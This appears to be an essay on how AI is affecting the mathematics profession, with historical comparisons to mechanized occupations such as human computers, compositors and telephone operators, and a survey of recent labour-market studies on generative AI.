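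On 21 September, nine days before the fiscal year ended, Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF was still more than a billion dollars behind on grants. He dates the slowdown to President Trump's return to the White House, over a year before the first big AI result. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) describes twenty years in which politicians gave the agency more duties but little more money.

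These totals cover all the sciences together, and a separate figure for mathematics is hard to find. Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, reports that physics had a smaller drop than other fields in the part of NSF that also funds mathematics.

AI can still reduce funding for mathematics without replacing any mathematicians. According to an NSF employee who spoke anonymously, most of the withheld billion went to a programme for subjects such as advanced materials and AI. Politicians can also use AI to argue for moving money elsewhere. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an article in Understanding AI, draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians and others at the mathematicians' world congress in July. Two people pointed its reporter to a White House report that wanted to move resources away from "legacy"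 research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study.

In September, Stone (2026), NSF's acting head, described the agency's plans in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* as consistent with the White House's vision for science. He promised to use AI to speed up discovery, but also to keep investing in students and early-career researchers. The fall in grants began a year too early for AI to be a likely cause. It seems more likely that AI will make the lost money harder to win back.

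### AI companies as employers

AI companies, at least, want mathematicians more than before. Jacob Tsimerman announced in July, the day he received a Fields Medal, that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. Anthropic already employed Levent Alpöge, the number theorist behind the Riemann proof. Bessis noticed in the spring that many younger mathematicians were joining AI companies, and wrote that he would probably do the same in their place.

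It is unclear how many mathematicians have taken jobs at AI companies, or what they are paid. Bessis had heard that start-ups working on AI for mathematics were raising hundreds of millions of dollars, which puzzled him because hardly anyone buys pure mathematics. He concluded that investors were paying for the claim that AI had conquered mathematics as it had conquered chess and Go. If he is right, these jobs depend on mathematics remaining a good way to show what AI can do, and it may stop being one once the famous problems are solved. The jobs also fit well with Autor and Thompson's model, in which experts' pay peaks shortly before machines finish learning their work.

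Companies also pay mathematicians to write test problems, but as with salaries, little is known about how much. Some of the best-known testing was unpaid. In February eleven prominent mathematicians released ten research questions under the name First Proof to find out what AI could do. Google, OpenAI and others tried to solve them. OpenAI could not tell which of its own answers were correct, and academics checked them without pay.

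In *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics*, Guillen (2026) says he thinks mathematicians have talked too much about their feelings and too little about their material interests, and that they have been giving their expertise to AI companies "or selling it for nothing". He suggests a special tax on large technology companies, a licence fee, or part public ownership of firms that build on federally funded research. He admits he has no complete plan.

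### Whether machines can do the whole job

Schneier and Rafi's August essay is the best-argued case that AI couldn't do all of mathematicians' work at the time. They sorted AI's successes into two groups. Some were counterexamples, which are hard to find among a vast number of possibilities but easy to check. The others applied a known technique where no expert had thought to try it. AI used algebraic number theory to disprove Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, and Schneier and Rafi thought a specialist in that subject who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. AI had not yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem. They expected that to change "sooner rather than later".

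The Navier–Stokes proof soon made their broader claim about experienced mathematicians out of date, but the narrower one about theory is harder to judge. Baker credits the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with key ideas behind the Navier–Stokes solution, so AI may again have built on concepts that people supplied. The Riemann proof may or may not contain a new theory, and people had not yet had time to understand it when DeepTech wrote about it three days after its release.

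Predictions in this area have tended to underestimate AI. DeepTech reports that about a month before that proof, Terence Tao had guessed that humans and AI together would settle the Riemann hypothesis around 2050. Tsimerman told Understanding AI that people were first sure AI would never do mathematics, then sure it would never do research, and that he saw no reason to trust the same claim about building theories.

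Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, doesn't think the remaining gap matters much for people who prove theorems. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, he wrote, as quoted in Quanta Magazine, that he never expects to prove another theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". The 700 solutions in October and the Riemann proof in November have made his view look more reasonable. In September, Baker could still object that his notebooks held dozens of problems that the public models couldn't solve. But companies' internal models were ahead of the public ones, so those problems were probably a poor guide to what AI could do.

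Ken Ono, a number theorist who left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, went further. Two days after the same announcement, he told about 150 people at Berkeley that the students among them might be graduating into a profession "that might not even exist". The audience was angry and kept interrupting. Ono's prediction calls for some caution because his employer's business is automating mathematics, but he may still be right.

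His conclusion, unlike Aaronson's, depends on universities paying mathematicians for theorems. If Baker is right that they pay mainly for teaching, a mathematician can keep her job even when she is no longer needed for proofs. When machines took over calculation, the human computers who did it for a living lost their jobs, but many people stayed in mathematics. At the July congress, the Fields Medalist Yu Deng expected people to keep a role again, with AI handling the technical details and people supplying the ideas. This division can last only while machines are unable to produce some of those ideas.

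### A profession that rewards the wrong thing

Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, thinks the profession made itself vulnerable to AI by always awarding jobs and prizes for theorems, when its real product is understanding. This worked because a person could hardly ever solve a hard problem without inventing new concepts, so a theorem was good evidence of them, but an AI can prove a theorem without inventing any.

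The reward system also discourages people from writing a more usable version of a proof once someone else has finished first. Bessis gives the example of the start-up Math Inc, which translated Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres into Lean, the proof-checking language. A group of volunteers had spent years on the same project, hoping to produce definitions that others could reuse. Math Inc finished first, with 200,000 lines of code that others could not easily build on. The volunteers could still have written the useful version, but they could no longer get the credit for being first.

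He then imagined a "nuclear scenario", in which an AI company releases a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two million lines long, that nobody understands. He thought this was a year away, though he did not expect it to happen exactly like that. It took well under a year, and the proof was more than eight times as long. He was less accurate about difficulty. In the same essay, he compared the First Proof questions to technical lemmas and placed several "oceans" between them and a real breakthrough, but AI crossed most of those oceans in a few months.

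Bessis made two predictions about the profession: "Students will desert. Money will dry up." The survey is consistent with the first, although it recorded answers to a questionnaire rather than actual departures. The second cannot be checked while NSF's own troubles are reducing funding regardless of automation.

Some evidence counts against his view that nobody will clean up the machines' work. In August OpenAI published an example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. It connected two earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly published a simpler version that took the result further, according to The Washington Post. Thom says the new concepts came out of people's work on the proof. But Kun and Thom had an unusually personal interest in that problem, and cleaning up 700 solutions released at once would take many mathematicians with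 a similar interest.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both in MIT's mathematics department, propose in *Mathematics of the Future* to change what the profession rewards. They want mathematicians to give up "ownership culture", which ranks people by who published what first, and to value judgment, explanation and teaching. Hiring committees would listen to candidates' talks, question them at length and look at how they mentor students, instead of relying on their papers.

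Their essay came out on 5 October, the day before OpenAI released its 700 solutions. The release weakens their case less than one might expect, because they had already allowed for AI so strong that human participation in research hardly matters. Even then, they argue, people would have to decide which questions are worth answering and explain the answers to others. Some of their other reasons are institutional. Donors have endowed many posts specifically for mathematics, and universities generally can't spend that money on anything else. Students also still attend lectures in person, although excellent ones have been free online for years.

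These are fairly good reasons to expect existing posts to survive, but weaker reasons to expect new ones. The weakest is that mathematicians who leave academia have always found good jobs. Employers in industry want results, and can buy the same AI as everyone else. The new hiring criteria also have a drawback. Bessis dislikes the rule that only theorems count, but grants that it protected mathematics from favouritism, because a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it. A committee that judges understanding by conversation will find it easier to prefer people like its own members.

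### Who would pay

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at both Harvard and OpenAI, finds the history of research funding reassuring. In *Math after AI*, an essay on his blog Windows on Theory, he writes that states began to pay for pure research only with the royal academies and research universities, from the seventeenth century onwards. Before that, and for a long time alongside it, scientists supported themselves in other ways. Galileo had the Medicis as patrons, Fermat practised law, Newton ran the Royal Mint and Lavoisier collected taxes. Barak argues that the funding of mathematics can change again, since it has changed so often, and that education will remain one of its main purposes.

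His history is sound but less comforting than he suggests. Patrons and day jobs supported a handful of people, while American universities now award nearly two thousand doctorates in mathematics and statistics a year. Mathematics could survive a return to such arrangements and still lose most of its present jobs. Patrons also choose whom to favour. Guillen thinks the AI companies are already building a patronage system around access to their unreleased models, in which scientists sign non-disclosure agreements to see results and everyone else gets an occasional free month of a chatbot.

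Barak also expects AI to find abstractions that help people understand its discoveries, much as a few years of university now cover centuries of physics. The Riemann proof does not fit this expectation well so far, though it is only two weeks old.

Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, described several possible futures to The Washington Post. Mathematics might come to resemble software engineering, with hundreds of people working on one problem, or physics, with AI models used as particle accelerators are now. It might also resemble a museum, where curators choose among the machines' discoveries. Bubeck did not put it in terms of jobs, but mathematics would employ far fewer people as a museum than as a software industry, because museums need far fewer curators than software companies need engineers.

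### Credit and the next generation

Losses of credit are better documented than losses of pay. One survey respondent's research group showed unfinished work to a visiting student, who later sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another respondent has seen AI results put an end to collaborators' papers. A third advises against mentioning open problems in a paper, since anyone can feed them to a model. Mathematicians seem to be starting to keep their work secret again, much as they did in sixteenth-century Italy, where, as Barak describes, they won jobs in equation-solving duels and so hid their formulas.

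Senior people can also lose credit. Baker complains that much of the news coverage of Navier–Stokes did not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. He had expected the solution of such a problem to feel like a triumph, but it felt like "an indescribable loss".

The sense of being needed is harder to measure, but it comes up throughout the survey. By Romero's count, 86 respondents, about a third of those who answered, would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on, and six would be very happy. About 77 percent felt less motivated to do research because of AI, while 10 percent felt more motivated. One respondent now values their earlier papers less because a model could probably have produced many of them in one attempt. But another "just wanted to know" the answers and doesn't care much where they come from.

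These losses can reduce mathematicians' income because hiring committees still count papers. A doctoral student who avoids AI to learn the subject properly said in the survey that students who use it publish more and may look better to employers. Some respondents have dropped projects because a model might finish in an afternoon what would take them two months. Another imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of computing and a postdoc at $40,000 a year. That choice is an example of Restrepo's ceiling on pay, but only if the administrator thinks a postdoc's job is to produce proofs.

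Discouraged students might also stay away, though at first this would affect jobs less than Romero's title suggests. Mathematics trains many more people than it gives permanent posts to, so many could leave before any university had trouble filling a post. Those who remained would face less competition. However, the people with the best offers elsewhere may go first. Departments also rely on graduate students to teach undergraduates, and if fewer came, departments would have to pay someone else to do that teaching or offer less of it.

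The damage could be greater in the long run. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, treats the paid profession as a proxy for some people having the time and resources to think deeply about mathematics, which it considers more important. Without newcomers, eventually nobody would have that opportunity.

Mathematicians have abandoned a single subfield before, without any machines being involved. Early in his career William Thurston, who later won a Fields Medal, proved one dramatic theorem after another about foliations, a topic in geometry, but explained them less well than he proved them. By his account, which Understanding AI retells, other mathematicians concluded that there was little left for them to do, and the subfield died. They could move to another part of mathematics, but that option helps less if a student expects AI to get there first as well.

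## Earlier occupations whose skilled work was mechanized

Mathematics has lost a paid occupation to machines before. Until the mid-twentieth century, a computer was a person who calculated for a living. Newspaper compositors, cinema musicians and telephone operators also lost skilled work to machines, and London's taxi drivers may be losing theirs now. Most of these changes happened long enough ago that their outcomes are known, unlike the effect of AI on mathematicians.

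### Human computers

Observatories and laboratories paid human computers to do long calculations accurately by hand. The historian David Alan Grier begins his book about them, *When Computers Were Human*, with the return of Halley's Comet in 1758, according to the Mathematical Association of America's review.

The skill required of human computers varied widely. The Mathematical Tables Project, a job-creation scheme of the 1930s, had to hire people with almost no skills. Stern, in *When Computers Were Human*, a reader's review of the same book, writes that people who had mastered only addition did much of the project's work and were not allowed to subtract. NACA, the US aeronautics agency that later became NASA, recruited women with science degrees, according to the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*. At its Langley laboratory, they analysed data with mechanical calculators.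 The notice for a lecture by Grier, PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society* (2001), describes human computers as knowledgeable people who would have become scientists in other circumstances, a description that fits Langley much better than the Tables Project.

Electronic computers took over the arithmetic, which was all that the people who did the adding had been hired to do. Experts were still needed to plan the calculations by breaking each formula into steps so simple that someone who could only add could carry them out. This planning was the expert task in the Tables Project, and it closely resembles what programmers do now.

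Human computers disappeared quickly in the mid-twentieth century, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Before computers, there were these humans*. But some employers kept them much longer. NASA dates the work of Langley's women computers from the mid-1930s into the 1980s. Dudley Observatory's *What Happened to the Women Computers?* mentions people who remember departments of women doing low-level mathematical work as late as the 1970s. Low wages may explain some of the delay. Employers could afford large teams because they paid women less, which would have given them less reason to buy machines. National figures for the occupation's size or pay are hard to find. Individual careers are also difficult to trace because, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018), the computers' names never appeared on reports.

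The careers that historians have traced mostly went well. NASA reports that Vera Huckel and Helen Willey stayed at Langley for decades. Dorothy Vaughan became a programmer and Mary Jackson an engineer. Many of NACA's computers sought further training, but the number who became programmers is unknown. They were also graduates working for an agency that grew enormously during the space race, whereas a Tables Project worker who could only add probably had no comparable job to move into.

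### Newspaper compositors

Compositors turned a journalist's text into metal type. In the 1850s, when American typographers founded a national union, setting a newspaper took far more hours than writing it, according to the union history APWU (2003). By the twentieth century, Linotype operators cast the text from molten lead, other printers arranged the pieces into pages, and proofreaders checked the result.

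From the 1960s, newspapers replaced lead type with "cold type", which they produced photographically and later by computer. Once reporters typed their stories into terminals, nobody needed to retype them. Page layout on a screen then removed most of the compositors' remaining work. Their work went from partly to almost fully automated within about twenty years.

The printers' union delayed automation in New York. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported that when the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the savings on wages, and the publisher gave up the machine. In 1974 the union let the city's leading papers automate in return for lifetime jobs for the existing printers, an agreement that closed the trade to almost everyone else. Newspapers elsewhere adopted cold type sooner, with "devastating consequences for the typographers", according to an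 account that History of Information reproduces.

The number of compositors eventually fell close to zero. In Australia the compositing trades vanished in the 1980s, according to the Old Treasury Building, a museum in Melbourne. Most American newspapers no longer have a composing room, and the once-powerful International Typographical Union shrank until it merged with the communication workers' union, according to Printing Impressions' *ITEMS of interest*. Union pay scales are a poor guide to what compositors lost, because they apply only to people who still have a job.

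Cheaper typesetting did not help compositors, although people now produce far more typeset pages than in 1960. Grier writes in *Text, Translation, and the End of the Unified Press* that publishers generally saw computers as tools for converting information from one form to another, not as a way to expand. The growth came later, from office workers and students who set their own documents on desktop computers and did not need compositors.

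Time had expected displaced typographers to find work in print shops outside the newspaper business, and journalists to fare worse if papers closed. But the print shops bought computers too, and a worker who takes the same skill to another employer is protected only until that employer also mechanizes the work.

Some printers stayed on and worked with the new equipment. One of them, a woman named Zalph, describes the change in an oral history published by History Matters. The old shop was one huge room where she could see everyone working. Afterwards the staff sat in "little cubby holes", divided into people who worked with lasers, computers or terminals. Although she kept her job, she liked the old shop much better and lost a good part of her enjoyment of the work.

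### Theatre musicians

Silent films needed live music, and by 1926 around 22,000 musicians worked in American film theatres, a fifth of the musicians' union, according to Local 802 AFM's *Musicians vs. the Talkies*. Sound film replaced live performance in theatres with recordings, which still required musicians. Auckland Star's *Talkie Victims* (1930) reported that 400 musicians in New York and Hollywood studios were making recordings that theatres repeated 17,000 to 20,000 times. Sound film let a few musicians reach a very large audience, as the phonograph does in Rosen's superstar theory.

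The union taxed members' earnings, so its accounts provide a yearly count of working musicians. According to an August article by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931), 19,780 theatre musicians paid the tax in 1928–29, 13,860 in 1929–30 and 9,795 in 1930–31, which means half of the jobs disappeared in two years.

The Great Depression began during those years and could account for some of the losses. In Britain, 4,478 people were registered as unemployed musicians in June 1931, but the labour minister told Parliament she had no information on how many of them had lost their work to sound film (Hansard (1931)). To reduce the Depression's effect on their findings, the American officials chose to study Washington, D.C. They believed it had suffered less than any other city of its size, and all its film theatres had installed sound. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) published the results in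 a November article. The city's theatres were segregated, and the article lists those for Black audiences separately.

| Washington film theatres | Permanent musicians before | Permanent musicians after |
|---|---|---|
| Large theatres with films, variety acts and some concerts | 78 | 61 |
| First-class city-centre theatres, films only | 58 | 8 |
| Smaller city-centre theatres, films only | 5 | 0 |
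| First-class neighbourhood theatres, films only | 15 | 1 |
| Smaller neighbourhood theatres, films only | 14 | 0 |
| Theatres for Black audiences | 23 | 2 |

More than three quarters of the musicians kept their jobs where the orchestra was part of the show, compared with 9 out of 92 in the white theatres, where it only accompanied the film. As in chess, demand for the performer held up better than demand for the work as a means to something else, and a musician might not have known which kind her job depended on until recordings arrived. Theatre owners had little reason to regret the change, because recorded music did not keep audiences away. Weekly cinema attendance in the United States rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, by Local 802's figures. The union tried to turn audiences against recorded music with an advertisement in some 600 newspapers that showed a robot brutally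 plucking a harp (Time's *Weber v. Robots*).

The large theatres protected musicians' jobs only temporarily. In 1922 the United States had nearly 1,000 theatres for vaudeville, or variety shows. By 1931 most had become cinemas, and managers who needed to save money were cutting the remaining live acts first. The musicians lost their jobs along with them. Audiences would still listen to an orchestra, but they mostly came for the film.

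Musicians who kept theatre jobs in Washington earned $75 to $90 a week. Radio offered some new work but paid much less. Over four weeks in April 1931, one Washington station paid 81 musicians an average of about $63 each, less than a theatre musician earned in one week. The union's president estimated that 500 to 600 musicians nationwide made a living from radio.

The officials also tried to trace 101 white musicians who had lost theatre jobs under a union agreement of October 1930. About a year later, 11 had full-time work in music and 19 had part-time work such as teaching or broadcasting. Another 21 had changed occupation, 20 had left the city, and 22 had not worked since. The officials could not find the other eight.

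Projectionists gained from the same invention. Their union's contracts generally required two licensed operators for each sound projector, while silent film had needed only one operator and a boy. In Washington, 34 assistants earning about $15 a week became full operators earning at least $40. This did not help the musicians, because their union and the projectionists' union had no arrangement for moving people from one craft to the other.

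### London taxi drivers

London black cab drivers must pass the Knowledge, an exam on some 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross that usually takes three or four years of study. Satellite navigation, which became cheap in the 2000s, gives any driver a good route at once. It took over the most expert task in the job, while people still did the driving.

London had roughly 25,000 licensed taxi drivers when navigation devices became common and about as many ten years later, in the early 2010s. The law probably explains much of this. Only drivers who have passed the Knowledge may pick up passengers who hail them in the street, and a public authority sets the fares. Knowing the streets by heart could therefore stop being a scarce skill without immediately affecting the value of the licence.

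After Uber arrived in 2012, the number of private hire drivers, who must be booked in advance and don't need the Knowledge, rose from about 60,000 to more than 100,000. The number of taxi drivers fell by about a third by the mid-2020s. The total therefore grew, as Autor and Thompson's theory predicts when a machine takes over an expert task. But Uber's app makes the effect of automated navigation as hard to isolate in London as among American taxi drivers. Most of London's drivers are also self-employed, and reliable figures for their incomes before and after are hard to find.

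Many taxi drivers did not have to leave the trade, because they could keep their licences and work with fewer passengers. An occupation like this can shrink without dismissals, as older drivers retire and fewer people think three years of study is worthwhile.

### Telephone operators, city by city

None of these histories includes a good comparison group. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) has one for American telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about 2 percent of working women in the US had this job, most of them young. Mechanical switching, which let callers dial for themselves, covered over half of the network by 1940.

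Nationally, the number of operators in the telephone industry did not fall until the 1930s. It grew from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, even though about a third of telephones had dials by 1930, because people were making so many more calls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) calculated that AT&T's Bell companies would have needed 69,421 more operators in 1930 if each operator had handled only as many calls as in 1921.

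The study is convincing because AT&T mechanized one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not change until March 1939. A national change, such as the Depression or the spread of high schools, would have reached both towns at about the same time. If young women's work changed after 1924 in Lawrence but not in Lowell, dial telephones are a much more plausible cause than a national change.

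Feigenbaum and Gross made this comparison for 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 changed over by 1940. They found the changeover dates in AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Smaller cities were useful because they usually switched all at once, within a few minutes.

AT&T did not choose which cities to automate at random. If it had started where the economy was booming, displaced operators would have found work easily and the comparison would have understated the harm. City size was by far the best predictor of a changeover, so Feigenbaum and Gross controlled for it. They also checked that young women's employment had followed similar trends across cities beforehand, and that the results did not change when they controlled for each city's expected job growth.

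When a city switched to dial, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. To trace the existing operators, including those who had married and changed their names, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had compiled online. They linked about 27,000 operators to their entries in the next census. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods, and looked at how the difference varied between cities with and without dial.

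| Effect of dial on existing operators, up to ten years later | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | 8 percentage points less likely |
| Working at all, if over 25 at the start | about 7 points less likely |
| In a lower-paid occupation, if still working | about 10 points more likely |
| Typical pay of their occupation, if still working | about 5 percent lower |

The effect on employment was smaller and less certain for women who had been 25 or younger. Because the census did not record incomes until 1940, Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each woman the typical pay of her occupation. The pay figures therefore understate or overstate some losses. For example, a former operator who became a badly paid typist is counted as earning a typist's typical pay.

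Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. The share with jobs did not fall measurably. More became typists and secretaries, and more worked in restaurants, especially those under 21. In that youngest group, the average occupation paid about 2 percent less than before. These estimates are inconclusive, however. They are barely precise enough to suggest that some of the lost jobs were replaced, and a 10 percent rise or fall in young women's wages could have gone undetected.

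Feigenbaum and Gross think the recovery happened because employers found new work for the young women who would have become operators. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper telephone calls can't explain the recovery, because telephone companies usually raised their charges when they installed dial. The new work looks like Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect, but it depended on the state of the economy. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the changeover.

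Employers wanted telephone operators who were high school graduates with good hearing, a pleasing voice and quick hands, and as many as 40 percent left each year. Because operators were not intellectual experts, the study cannot show what happens to people who have trained for a decade, or to the quality of difficult work. It does show that one machine can have opposite effects on people at different stages of their careers. Operators over 25, who had usually chosen to stay in the job, lost most. A mathematician of 45 has far more invested in one skill than those operators had, so the gap between generations should be at least as wide in mathematics.

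The good result for newcomers may be harder to repeat with AI. Mechanical switches could only connect calls, so a girl who could no longer become an operator could safely learn to type, but a student who gives up mathematics for programming may find that the same AI can do that work too. AT&T also took nearly a century to finish automating call switching, though the technology had existed since the 1880s (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). Operators in many cities therefore had years to see the change coming.

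### What a few famous cases can establish

These histories show that an occupation can vanish while some of its members go on to better work, as at Langley, or keep its numbers for years after its main skill has become common, as in London. They are also good evidence about mechanisms, such as the contract that doubled the number of licensed projectionists at each machine.

Famous examples of mechanized occupations are very poor evidence of how often occupations disappear, because they overrepresent the ones that did. People write books about human computers and record the memories of printers because those jobs no longer exist. Few would write the history of an occupation that continued after a machine changed some of its tasks. Accounting clerks, whose pay rose as computers took over basic bookkeeping, seldom appear in lists of automation's victims or survivors.

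The conclusion also depends on the end date. In 1931 projectionists were the clearest winners from sound film, but digital projection has since eliminated most of their jobs. A historian could therefore use them to illustrate either gains or losses from new technology.

Official lists of occupations can have the opposite bias, because they may leave out trades that machines have already destroyed. The data behind Autor and Thompson's 303 occupations begin in the late 1970s, when hardly anyone still worked as a human computer, so the loss of that trade does not appear in them. Today's employment statistics are closer to a sample chosen without regard to outcomes, because they include both translators and radiologists, whatever happens to either group.

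## Employment statistics since generative AI arrived

Most studies of generative AI and jobs compare the years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The end of the pandemic and the steep rise in interest rates that began in March 2022 also affected jobs in this period. To separate out the effect of AI, economists check whether the gap widened between occupations where a language model could do much of the work and those where it could do little. This method, called difference-in-differences, is misleading if something other than AI hurt the first group more, and most disputes about these studies are about whether that happened.

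### Freelancers

Any effect of generative AI on jobs should appear early on freelance platforms, because a client who wants one product description can get it from a chatbot and never post the job. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer* explains that employment contracts, by contrast, adjust slowly, and that ordinary jobs bundle many tasks, including some that AI can't do.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, relative to those in less affected occupations. Designers and illustrators lost about as much after two image generators came out in 2022. The average freelancer made only about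 $200 a month on the platform, so 5.2 percent is about $10. Good reviews and long experience did not reduce the losses, and the best freelancers may have lost more than the rest. The true losses could well be larger, because the sample includes only people who still had an active profile in April 2023, but some freelancers may have found other work off the platform.

Clients' postings fell much further. Demirci and colleagues examined 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Postings for easily automated work, such as writing and coding, fell by 21 percent relative to manual-intensive work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, also cites their figure for image creation, a fall of 17 percent. The 21 percent and 2 percent figures may be compatible. If some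 freelancers leave, those who stay share the remaining postings and may each have nearly as much work as before. The studies behind the two figures also use different comparison groups.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted freelance job postings into 116 groups of skills and used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT could replace, complement or not affect each group. Demand for replaceable skills fell 20 to 50 percent below its previous trend, with the largest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for the other skills grew. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* lists proofreading, translation and data science among the losers. Demand for chatbot development and explainer videos rose. Jobs for freelancers with little experience fell especially sharply.

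A later study suggests how that last result and the losses of top freelancers on Upwork could both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) analysed 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They built a model that uses each freelancer's profile, reviews and hourly rate to predict how much work she gets, and measured how much each of these contributes to the prediction. In the most exposed kinds of work, education, experience and reputation together came to matter 7.8 percent less than in unexposed work, and price 1.1 percent more. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, and the effects were still growing when the data ended.

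A client who expects any competent person with a chatbot to deliver a usable text has less reason to pay extra for an excellent writer. So beginners may lose jobs because the simplest work disappears, while experts may lose their advantage in the work that remains. But the 7.8 percent is a change in how well credentials predict demand and doesn't directly measure pay. Siddiq and Zhang also saw most of each profile only as of March 2026, and clients may have seen something different when they hired.

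Ryan Stevens's *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses data from Ramp, whose software manages business expenses, to study the clients. Freelance platforms received 0.66 percent of these firms' spending at the end of 2021 and 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Slashdot's *New Study Tracks How Businesses Quietly Replaced Freelancers With AI Tools*. The share going to AI providers rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that hired freelancers in 2022 had stopped by 2025, according to FAI's *The Bottom Rung*. But AI's share grew by more than five times as much as the freelancers' share fell, so most of the AI spending must have replaced something else or paid for something new. The starting point may also be unusually high, because remote work was booming in 2021.

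Some freelance work has grown more ambitious. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compared what people use ChatGPT for with what clients request on Upwork, and found no simple pattern of one replacing the other. Projects that involved AI had fixed-price budgets about 52 percent higher than other projects of the same kind posted in the same month. They also combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before, so the bigger budgets don't necessarily mean higher hourly pay.

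### Translators

Translators have competed with free software for longer than most professionals. Google Translate became available as a phone app in 2010. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compares 695 local labour markets in the United States and reports that translator employment did worse where more people used the app. Local differences in use could have causes that also affect demand for translators, such as a change in the number of immigrants. The paper therefore repeats the analysis with an instrumental variable, a method that tries to use only the differences in adoption unrelated to local demand for translators, and reports a similar result. Employers' demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs also fell.

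National totals looked very different for years. The number of language professionals in the United States almost tripled over two decades, and the OECD concluded that machine translation had not replaced them between 2015 and 2019. Both findings can be right if demand for translation was growing quickly and the app only slowed the growth.

The occupation has since started to shrink. Translators' share of US employment is almost 20 percent below its peak, and their typical pay is now consistently below that of workers in general, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. Their share fell partly because other occupations grew, but the number of translators has also fallen markedly. This roughly matches the earlier example of the consultants, whose hours rose for a while and then dropped quickly.

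Autor and Thompson's theory predicts lower pay but more jobs when machines take over an expert task. Translators' pay fell as predicted, but so did their employment. Many translators now do post-editing, correcting a machine's draft, and the OECD noted concerns that this would lower their wages. Employment fell either because customers don't want enough extra translation to make up for the time saved, or because many customers now use the machine's text without paying anyone to check it.

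### Young workers on American payrolls

The most debated evidence about employees comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. The newest version, from August, covers data up to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by "exposure", a rating made with GPT-4 of how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to automation by language models.

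Since November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall has grown from 15 percent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among workers over 25. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, so there is no sign of mass unemployment caused by AI.

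Firms reduced these jobs by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Employment also varied with how people in each occupation used AI, as measured from records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. An increase of one standard deviation in handing whole tasks to the model went with about 10 percent lower employment of workers aged 22 to 25. Working through tasks with the model went with slightly higher employment of workers over 40. Base pay grew at much the same rate in exposed and other jobs, although the data omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs.

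*Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, attributes the decline in an earlier version of these data to interest rates. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet find it implausible that firms across the economy had reorganized around a new and unreliable chatbot by then.

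They also explain why any hiring freeze appears to single out young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and nobody replaces them. Older groups keep their size because younger colleagues move up into them. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is right.

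In a February reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conceded that other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall, since the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 once they accounted for other changes at each firm. They did not accept that interest rates explain the rest. Jobs sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap has kept widening since rates stabilized and began to fall. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

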